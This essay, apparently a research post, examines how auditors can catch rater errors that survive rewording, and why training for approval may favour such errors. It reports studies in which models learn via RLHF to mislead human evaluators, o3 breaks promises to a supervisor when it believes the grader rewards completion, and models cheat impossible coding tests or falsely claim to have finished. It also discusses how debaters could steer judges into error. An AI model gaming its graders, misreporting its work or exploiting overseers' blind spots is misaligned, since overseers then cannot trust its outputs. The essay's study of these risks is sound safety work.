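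The result of a check can depend on which part of an item the auditor rewords. Fluri and colleagues also tested a model that judges whether the facts of a legal case amount to a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its verdict, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its findings of "no violation". Researchers can find that fact by looking inside the model, but an auditor of human raters would have to guess which fact mattered most to them.

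Fluri and colleagues warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". A program that misjudges a chess position in the same way however it is presented would pass these tests. So would many people who fall for the lure in the bat-and-ball problem. The lure is always twice the right answer, so both rise or fall together when the prices change, and a check on how the answers change would find nothing wrong.

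*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models. The best check compared a forecaster's probability for two events together with its probability for the first multiplied by its probability for the second given the first. Mismatches between the two correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions from news articles. A simpler check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, gave correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that failed it more tended to be slightly more accurate.

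Paleka and colleagues note that better models are both more accurate and more consistent, which accounts for part of these correlations. They also note that a forecaster who says 50% to everything would pass several of the checks. When they adjusted a forecaster to do better on one check, it did not reliably improve on the others or in accuracy. Training for accuracy can also improve one kind of consistency while worsening another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained on the outcomes of past events. By one measure, training reduced the model's inconsistency between paraphrases by 33% but increased its inconsistency between events and their opposites by 46%.

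Developers now also use AI judges in place of human raters. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts when they were shown the same pairs of answers again, with a reliability above 0.95. But when the researchers showed each pair in both orders, Qwen favored one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 62%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Repetition alone would have made both look like excellent judges. Swapping the order exposed their position bias, but it can't expose a preference for something in the answer itself, such as confident prose.

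Other checks look for contradictions across a whole set of verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts how many of a judge's preferences would have to change before they formed a single ranking. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's changes of belief are predictable from its starting belief. They shouldn't be, because a model that can predict how new evidence will change its belief should already have changed it. If a model's high estimates tend to rise further, it is therefore entrenching its first view. But a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score of zero, so this check also misses errors that the model never revises.

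Recent studies have measured how often language models' answers stay the same when a question is reworded. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70% to 85% of questions, and some of the most consistent models had low accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording turned right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse, for up to 23% of questions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that an equivalent wording corrects from errors that recur under every wording. If a rewording produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge it needed, but an error that recurs doesn't show that it did.

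Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that recurring errors do not go away as models grow. They repeated each question without rewording it and called an error self-consistent if all 15 further samples had the same meaning as the first answer. Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As in the worked audit, a consistency check would miss a growing share of the errors that remained.

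One standard way to detect a model's errors is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether they disagree. Tan and colleagues measured how often this method rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, with 0.5 being the score for guessing. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the method scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that stayed the same.

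A second model helped, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions on which one model consistently made the same error, a larger model from another company consistently made that error on only 9.6%. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) likewise found that the same question could produce a repeated error in one model and varying errors in another. According to *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model need not be stronger. On a broad test of knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family was as good a checker as a much more capable one.

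A second human rater is less likely to help when the error is a cognitive illusion, because most people make such errors in the same direction. Two people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong will usually both answer 10 cents.

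## Would a system trained for approval find the errors that pass the check?

In the worked audit, the auditor withdrew the flagged outputs and nothing replaced them, so the number of framing-robust errors could only fall. A system in training keeps producing new outputs, and each round makes it more likely to produce the kinds that scored well in the previous round. If developers reward outputs for passing the invariance check, robust errors can therefore become more common relative to fragile ones in every round.

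Suppose, as in the audit, that 20% of a system's errors are robust, and that 95% of the robust errors and 10% of the fragile ones pass the check. Suppose also that each round makes each kind of output more or less common in proportion to the share of it that passed. If r is the ratio of robust to fragile errors, then

new r = r × 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5 × r

The ratio of robust errors to other errors starts at 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, and rises to about 2.4 after one round and 22.6 after two. Robust errors go from 20% of all errors to 70% and then 96%. This can happen even if the system knows nothing about raters or their illusions and isn't trying to mislead anyone.

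This compares errors only with other errors. The effect on the total depends on how often sound outputs pass. In the audit, 90% of them passed, which gives the following figures.

| | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 10 | After 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are robust | 20% | 70% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Share of all outputs that are wrong | 10% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 49% |

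At first the check removes three-quarters of the errors. Then errors slowly return, because robust errors pass slightly more often (95%) than sound outputs do (90%). These rates are invented, and the return depends entirely on the gap between them. If 95% of sound outputs also passed, about 2% of outputs would stay wrong indefinitely. If 98% of sound outputs passed, the robust errors would halve about every 22 rounds.

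The argument rests on three assumptions. Some errors have to survive every presentation in the check. The system has to produce these errors at least occasionally, because training can't favour an output that never occurs. And these errors have to score better than correct work if the total number of errors is to increase. Otherwise they only outlast other errors. The calculation also keeps the pass rates fixed. As with a repeated audit, later rounds would probably catch a smaller share of the fragile errors, so the ratio would grow by less than 9.5 times.

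Ordinary training for approval doesn't test whether raters would still accept an error if it were presented differently. A rater who sees each output once will approve errors that are convincing in only that presentation as well as errors that are convincing in any, so the training doesn't favour the second kind. Evidence that it produces errors people accept is therefore not yet evidence that it produces errors they would accept however an auditor presented them.

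### What a reward brings with it

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare this with a similar effect in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system produces outputs, receives scores for them and becomes likelier to produce outputs like the ones that scored well. They show that the average level of any fixed trait of the outputs changes according to an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation:

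change in average trait = Cov(w, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an output has, and w is the factor by which a round of training multiplies that output's probability. Cov(w, s), their covariance, is the average of w × s minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more common.

The calculation with robust errors is a simple case. Let s be 1 for a robust error and 0 for a fragile one. On average, 27% of errors pass the check, so w is 0.95 ÷ 0.27, or 3.52, for robust errors and 0.10 ÷ 0.27, or 0.37, for fragile ones. The covariance is 0.2 × 3.52 − 0.2 = 0.50, so the share of robust errors rises from 20% to 70%.

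Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, not on whether it had the trait. The trait still spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. A trait that none of the answers had could not spread, so the selection argument has to assume that the system can produce robust errors.

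They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. If the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. If they had been right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance with four options), it ignored them. The reward was always accurate, but the model still learned a habit that produced errors, because following suggestions had often been rewarded during training.

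This experiment involved no human raters and no check across presentations, so it supports only the general mechanism. The equation also accounts for a past change and doesn't predict the next one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for a language model's lines of reasoning under reinforcement learning, but its rule includes random noise, and training on one line of reasoning also affects the probability of others. Real training would be messier than multiplying by 9.5. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another way to measure such pressures and observes that the discussion of how traits spread is still mostly qualitative.

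### Programs that learned to steer people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* is an early demonstration, in simple choice tasks, that optimization can find human weaknesses. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) recorded people's choices and trained a neural network to predict them. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices towards a goal, and tested the adversary on new people.

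In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might pay a small reward. The adversary decided when each square would pay, but had to assign 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the square it was promoting 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from equal rewards. In another task, people had to press a key for one signal and hold back for a rarer one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 signals, and it raised average errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In a game of trust played for money, an adversary trained to maximize its own earnings earned more than one that repaid people at random. Another adversary, trained to make the outcome fair, narrowed the gap between the players' earnings.

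The adversaries found these weaknesses, without being given them, by training on a model of human behaviour, much as developers often train a language model against an automatic predictor of human ratings. But when the researchers trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm and then used it on their model of people, it achieved only 58%. An optimizer therefore needs a fairly accurate model of the people it is dealing with.

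Weaknesses also vary in how well they carry over from a model to people. In the task with the squares, the adversary steered the model 76% of the time and people 70%. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes to pictures, optimized to mislead image-recognition programs, also shifted what people saw, but far less than they misled the programs.

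Dezfouli and colleagues leave the relation between their adversaries' strategies and traditional cognitive biases to future research. The tasks have little in common with the bat-and-ball problem, because people were learning from rewards or reacting to signals and had no argument or sum to check.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a case closer to a rater's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would rate an output, then train the language model to score highly with it. Wen and colleagues trained models this way to answer questions about long stories, using two different reward models. They also trained a model to write programs, using a simple automatic test instead of a reward model. People then judged outputs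 from before and after the training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Stories, reward model built for the task | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
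| Judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The outputs became hardly any more accurate. People spent about as long on the outputs from after the training as on those from before it, and slightly longer on programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

The results for programs are the closest thing to a measurement of the selection argument. During training, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The human evaluators also relied mostly on a few simple tests, which they wrote themselves. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first of the evaluators' tests. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass them all, because training had shifted the errors away from what the evaluators tested.

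The tests that the evaluators thought of missed those errors, but the full set for each problem, 34 tests on average, caught them. Because each evaluator saw a question only once, the experiment can't show how many of the approved errors were framing-robust. Some evaluators might have changed their minds if they had seen the same output presented differently, or if they had had another ten minutes.

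Researchers also dispute whether normal training would produce such outputs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the stories. The language model received extracts so short that they estimate 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognize it, the model can raise its score only by sounding convincing.

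Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models, with a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of a trade-off between score and accuracy. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result.

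Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two columns of the table. The evaluators' mistakes were measured directly, but it is uncertain how often ordinary training would lead people to make them. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

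### Siding with the grader

The argument so far requires only blind selection. A system that tries to work out what its evaluator wants would be harder to audit, because it could adapt as soon as it learned that the check had changed. Under blind selection, new errors would spread only after further rounds of training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models behave this way. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards as long as the developers and the grader agree, so the researchers made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed.

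They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
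|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so it was learning that the grader rewards honesty that changed its behaviour. This is good if the grader does reward honesty, but a model that keeps promises for this reason may stop when it thinks the grader rewards something else.

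The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. They also tested harmless choices of coding style in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with fictional European laws. Across 14 sets of tasks, the late version followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did, while its choices between the other authorities changed less. The trend was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

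In a separate experiment, training that taught an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also made it much more sensitive to the grader's preferences. Its average shift in coding style towards the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The result doesn't hold for every model. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a course project that repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation. It uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training grows more varied, even if it is rare at first. The failed replication doesn't test this hypothesis.

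In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the grader is an automated process, not a human rater. The models also learned from the documents what the grader favored, so they didn't have to discover a flaw in its judgment. The experiment shows that some training makes a model give more weight to its evaluator's preferences, but not that the model would work out which mistakes a person can't see.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

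In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026) apply the selection argument to AI safety research itself. One leading proposal is to have AI systems do a growing share of the research used to decide whether the next generation of systems is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of the systems is trying to sabotage the work.

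They start from the claim that such research includes many tasks without clear criteria of success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. A system trained on human feedback for these tasks learns to produce research that looks correct to reviewers. Its remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers tend not to notice, and further training could make them even harder to spot.

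In most fields, later work exposes mistakes of this sort. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety researchers can't count on this, because the release of a dangerous system may be what exposes the mistake.

The claim that training concentrates mistakes where reviewers miss them rests on argument rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues do cite figures for other failures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But evaluators caught these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues describe many current errors as relatively easy to catch. The figures show that models sometimes fake success, but not whether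 undetected mistakes are becoming a larger share of the total. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment come closer to showing such a shift, though the reservations about that experiment still apply.

Mistakes can also get past reviewers without a cognitive illusion. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may overlook because they aren't looking for them. Other mistakes may depend on arguments that no human can follow. Either kind could pass a check across presentations, and psychologists' lists of biases would not help an auditor anticipate it.

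The paper adds that mistakes may be correlated. Ten research papers that all support the safety of a new system provide much less evidence than they seem to if they share a false assumption. An auditor who counts several verdicts from one rater as independent overestimates the evidence in the same way. Copies of one AI system share their training, and human reviewers share biases, so more reports and reviewers may add less evidence than their number suggests.

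### From laboratory puzzles to real outputs

None of these experiments shows a trained model relying on the bat-and-ball lure, the Moses illusion, base-rate neglect or the truth effect. They are evidence that optimization can find some human weaknesses and that training can make wrong outputs more convincing. It remains unknown whether optimization would find these particular illusions, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

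Psychologists, knowing the answers, wrote the puzzles to produce errors. Few of the outputs that raters see contain two prices that nearly satisfy a condition, or a name that almost fits. An illusion that comes up once in a thousand questions can have little effect on an average score, so training would favour it only weakly. Where the answer is known, as in all of these puzzles, developers can reward the right answer instead of the rater's approval.

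This objection is weaker for base-rate neglect, which affects doctors interpreting ordinary medical tests. It also can't rule out illusions that nobody has discovered. Researchers identify an illusion by comparing people's answers with the truth, so the known illusions come from questions with known answers. On the questions that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, people may share errors that nobody has been able to recognize.

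Honest work may also score as well as an illusion, though this varies among the four cases. Someone who misses the wrong name in a sentence about Moses and the Ark would be at least as happy with a sentence about Noah, so the rater doesn't penalize the error but doesn't prefer it to the truth either. Repetition makes true and false statements more believable to about the same degree, so a system could benefit from repeating itself while telling the truth. In the calculation, robust errors of these kinds would pass about as often as sound outputs, and their share would not grow at the expense of correct work.

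The bat-and-ball problem and base-rate neglect are more worrying because they can make a correct answer look wrong. A rater who is sure that the ball costs 10 cents will mark the correct answer, 5 cents, as a mistake, and one who believes that a positive test means an 80% chance of illness will reject the correct figure of 41%. Most people still got the bat-and-ball problem wrong when Meyer and Frederick suggested the right answer to them, so seeing it doesn't reliably help. If most raters are like this, the intuitive wrong answer will score better than the correct one, and a system optimized for their ratings will learn to give the wrong answer.

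Chandna and colleagues' result suggests a limit on when training for approval leads to errors that people accept. Once both the language model and the reward model could read the whole story, finding the right answer was an effective way to raise the score. Such errors should matter most where a system can't do the task well or the rater can't tell whether it has.

Even there, an optimizer might find easier ways to win approval. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) reports that reward models' scores correlated strongly with answer length, and that training on those scores consistently made answers longer. Wen and colleagues cite findings that people also approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or wordy. An optimizer can exploit these weaknesses on almost every question, whereas a lure needs the right kind of problem. Training is therefore likely to find them first. If developers noticed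 and corrected for them, the optimizer would be left with subtler ones.

A check across presentations may also miss the easy weaknesses. A long, confident answer stays that way when an auditor rewords the question, changes the typeface or moves the answer from first place to second. A rater who approves a wrong answer for its confidence may therefore approve it every time. That is a framing-robust error by the definition used here, although it involves none of the four illusions.

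## What can an audit do besides presenting the item again?

If raters approve a wrong answer in every version an auditor shows them, showing them another version won't expose the error. The auditor needs information that the verdicts don't contain, such as an answer known in advance, the reasoning behind a verdict, or some measure of the rater's doubt.

### Planting errors among the real items

An auditor can mix in items whose answers are already known and see how raters judge them. If raters approve 12 of 60 planted errors, they miss about 20% of errors of that kind. The auditor can then estimate how many real errors the raters missed, which the invariance check could not provide. For example, if the same raters have rightly rejected 400 of a system's outputs and they catch 80% of its errors, the system made about 500 errors and about 100 got through.

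An audit needs many planted items to show that a miss rate is low. A rater who misses one error in ten still has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, and a rater would have to catch about 300 in a row to rule out a miss rate of 1% with similar confidence.

The estimate also assumes that the real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* says that comparing ways of helping raters requires real-world tasks that people can't judge without help but that have some kind of ground truth. Such tasks are hard to find, because somebody must have established the answer to a question that raters can't answer on their own. The UK government's AI Security Institute suggests comparing human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warns that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check. In those fields, an auditor can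 test raters for known biases but not for undiscovered ones.

Training may shift a system's errors towards those that raters miss. Errors planted by a person would then be easier to catch than the system's own, and the auditor would underestimate the miss rate. Planting the system's past errors has the same drawback, because only those that somebody caught are available. Planting many errors may also make raters unusually alert, since people catch more wrong names in questions like the one about Moses when wrong names are more common.

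An auditor should also ask raters what is wrong with the items they reject. Someone who rejects a flawed proof because its notation looks odd hasn't found the flaw, and may approve a neater proof with the same flaw.

### Writing out the calculation

Planted items measure how often raters miss errors but don't help them find any. Asking raters to write out their calculations might help, but on the bat-and-ball problem that depends on what they write. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* describes evidence that most people reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. If they had to show their working, they would write down that subtraction, which is correct but doesn't answer the question they were asked.

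A better instruction is to test the answer against each condition in the problem by checking whether the two prices add up to $1.10 and whether they differ by $1.00. Even this may not be enough. Meyer and Frederick's abstract, quoted in *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams*, reports that many people keep their intuition "even when directly confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicts" it.

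Difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to be the main reason. In an experiment in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, people solved an average of 1.36 out of three problems with lures and 2.44 out of three similar problems without them. One of the problems without a lure was to find the price of a piece of fruit when a cake and the fruit cost $8.47 together and the cake costs $6.71. These numbers are more awkward than $1.10 and $1.00, although the problem needs only one subtraction.

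Written working is more useful when somebody else checks it. People noticed that $100 and $10 don't differ by $100 far more often when they hadn't worked out those prices themselves. A second person who sees only the prices and the conditions may therefore catch an error that the first person can't. Working can also reveal what a rater left out. Suppose a rater says that a positive test means an 80% chance of illness, but the calculation never uses the fact that 15% of people are ill. A checker who knows that it should can find the error without working out the correct answer.

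This remedy applies only to judgments that rest on a calculation. Noticing that Moses wasn't on the Ark involves no calculation, and neither does deciding how much we can learn about one AI model from an experiment on another.

### Splitting a judgment into parts

Some AI safety researchers hope to break hard judgments of every kind into easier ones. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, the researcher Beth Barnes described an idealized version of this. In this version, a good answer to a question is the one a person would give if they could ask copies of themselves smaller questions, and those copies could do the same, and so on.

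The method could work on the bat-and-ball problem if one person checked whether the proposed prices add up to the right total and another, who had not tried to solve the problem, checked whether they differ by the right amount. It is less certain to help with base rates. The useful questions there are how many ill people test positive and how many healthy people do, but someone who thinks the answer depends only on the test's accuracy sees no reason to ask about healthy people. Whoever splits the problem can therefore leave that question out, and the others may all answer their parts correctly without exposing the illusion.

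Splitting an argument into steps also creates more chances for a mistake. If an argument has 20 steps and raters misjudge 2% of steps at random, about a third of such arguments will contain at least one misjudged step. Asking three people about each step and taking the majority verdict cuts that share to about 2%. But if the mistakes come from an illusion that all three people share, the majority is wrong as often as one person is, and the share stays at about a third.

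UK AISI discusses further problems in a proposal to train AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue and people judge the small claims the argument depends on. An argument can contain a flaw that both debaters know is there but neither can locate. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that each part looks sound but the whole argument is not. And some truths may be known only from experience with many examples, with no chain of small steps leading to them.

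The auditor must then combine the verdicts on the parts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as verdicts on several parts that rest on the same assumption.

### How sure is the rater?

People often have some doubt about their wrong answers, so an auditor could ask raters how confident they are in their answers and recheck the ones they doubt. In *Biased but in Doubt*, people solved only 20% of base-rate problems in which a stereotype pointed to the wrong answer, and their confidence was about 10% lower than on control problems in which the stereotype pointed to the right one. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* reports average confidence of 78 when people followed the stereotype to a wrong answer and 87 when they correctly solved a version in which the stereotype and the base rates didn't conflict.

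These comparisons use matched control problems. An auditor of ordinary work doesn't have these, and so can't easily tell what counts as low confidence. In two experiments with 59 and 90 students, *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* found that people were as confident in their wrong answers to problems with lures as in their correct answers to general-knowledge questions. An auditor who rechecked every answer below a certain level of confidence would therefore recheck many correct answers to general-knowledge questions along with the wrong answers to problems with lures.

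Confidence is also much more informative about some errors than others. In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) gave people 15 tasks known to produce errors. The correlation between confidence and being right ranged from −0.13, on a task testing whether people expect extreme results to be followed by more average ones, to 0.39, on a task testing for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. They also found tentative evidence that the correlation was weaker for errors that come from a strong intuition, and these errors most resemble the illusions discussed here.

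In one version of the experiment, groups of ten chose an answer by voting, and each person could cast up to 100 votes for their own. The group does better than its average member if people who are wrong cast fewer votes. People cast an average of 75 votes for right answers and 58 for wrong ones. Since only 28% of answers were right, those averages would raise the right answer's share of the vote to about 33%. The improvement varied greatly between tasks, and voting hardly helped with base-rate neglect. Giving more weight to confident raters would probably help an auditor just as little with that error.

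With the Moses illusion, confidence fell least for the wrong answers that people kept. So although low confidence is a reason to recheck an item, high confidence is a poor reason to skip it.

### Twenty minutes of research

Raters can also look for evidence themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language.

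For each question, the freelancers first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but the freelancers knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes on online research without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions, written by GPT-4 and meant to help them check its answer.

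The guidance did not improve accuracy overall. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before, even when the answers were wrong. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

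Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but it is strong evidence only if the research would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and their research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise to 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or 79%. If they expose a wrong answer, their confidence in it should fall to zero. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%. More generally, people who judge correctly how much their research can reveal should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. The freelancers became more confident in theirs, so they probably overestimated how likely their searches were to expose a mistake. With only 12 wrong answers, though, the evidence online may have happened to be misleading for several of them.

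Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. People with the guidance moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as people without it did, but moved less towards its right ones, so the guidance made them more doubtful only where GPT-4 was right.

Recchia and colleagues had first tried a simpler experiment with 192 people, who each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who used it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Those who also read its arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time.

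The arguments for both sides produced no statistically significant overall gain. In an exploratory comparison, however, people who read both arguments were right more often when the model was wrong, according to the extended version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). A possible bonus of £6 made no significant difference.

The extended version also examines the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, combined what they learned by questioning it in several ways, or did both. Cross-examining the model can therefore expose some errors, much as an invariance check does, but not an error that the model repeats consistently.

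Earlier results were more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who worked with a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a right answer (4.5 on average) than in those that ended in a wrong one (5.6). They suggest that people mostly gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the difference in length is weak evidence by itself. But if people did use this strategy, it will stop helping once models can correctly answer every question that the raters can.

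These experiments used older models, simple forms of help and people without expertise in the subjects. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds, might do better.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, proposes a form of debate that tolerates some human mistakes without anyone having to find them. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones.

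1. One AI debater, Alice, claims that a statement is true. The other, Bob, tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob picks a set of questions on which to overrule the human judge. The set can contain at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each comes up.
3. Alice and Bob argue, and put the smaller questions on which they disagree to the judge.
4. Whenever one of these questions is in Bob's set, Bob replaces the judge's answer with any answer that helps Bob's case.
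5. The statement counts as established only if Alice still wins.

In symbols, let μ be the distribution of questions, and let R(x) be 1 if Bob overrules the judge on question x and 0 otherwise. Bob can choose any R for which

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, where x is drawn from μ

Letting Bob overrule the judge on a fraction ε of questions protects against human error, because he can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. A false claim that would lose in front of a perfect judge therefore loses here too, as long as Bob knows where the mistakes are. But Bob can also overrule correct answers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten. If Alice's case for a true claim depends on a single question, Bob overrules the judge on that question and wins. If Alice has 30 separate pieces of evidence and any 15 would be enough, the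 claim survives. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when there is an argument that withstands any set of answers Bob is allowed to overrule.

A real debater can't write out an answer to every possible question in advance. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. The developers test Cliff on questions sampled from μ to make sure it doesn't overrule the judge too often. Irving acknowledges that Cliff might have to think through a great deal beforehand, which could be very hard.

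The choice of μ matters as much as the choice of ε. μ could be the natural distribution of questions that people ordinarily face, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge, which may be very different. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but a debater that learned to win could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. For example, questions like the bat-and-ball problem are rare in everyday life, but nothing prevents a debater from asking one every time. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people are right about nearly all of them.

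Commenting on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with. Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive. For example, the human judge could be replaced with one that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and Alice could claim that a particular program will. Bob can overrule the judge on every question that bears on this program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. Bob therefore wins unless Alice can prove the claim alone, even though the judge never makes a mistake.

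Irving replied with two ways to set ε. In some cases, a team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and comparing ordinary judgments with theirs gives some idea of the error rate if μ is known. Otherwise, developers can raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted the second option "isn't amazing".

Neither way fully meets Dai's objection. A comparison with a better team counts only the errors that the team avoids, so the measured error rate will be too low if the team shares an illusion with ordinary raters. The philosophers who judged moral dilemmas, for example, were no less affected by order and wording than other academics. Raising ε until the work suffers shows how much error the system can guard against while still working well, but it doesn't measure how much error there is. The reply also doesn't address the example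 of the computer program. In the same discussion, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, so a debater might raise the error rate that the method treats as fixed.

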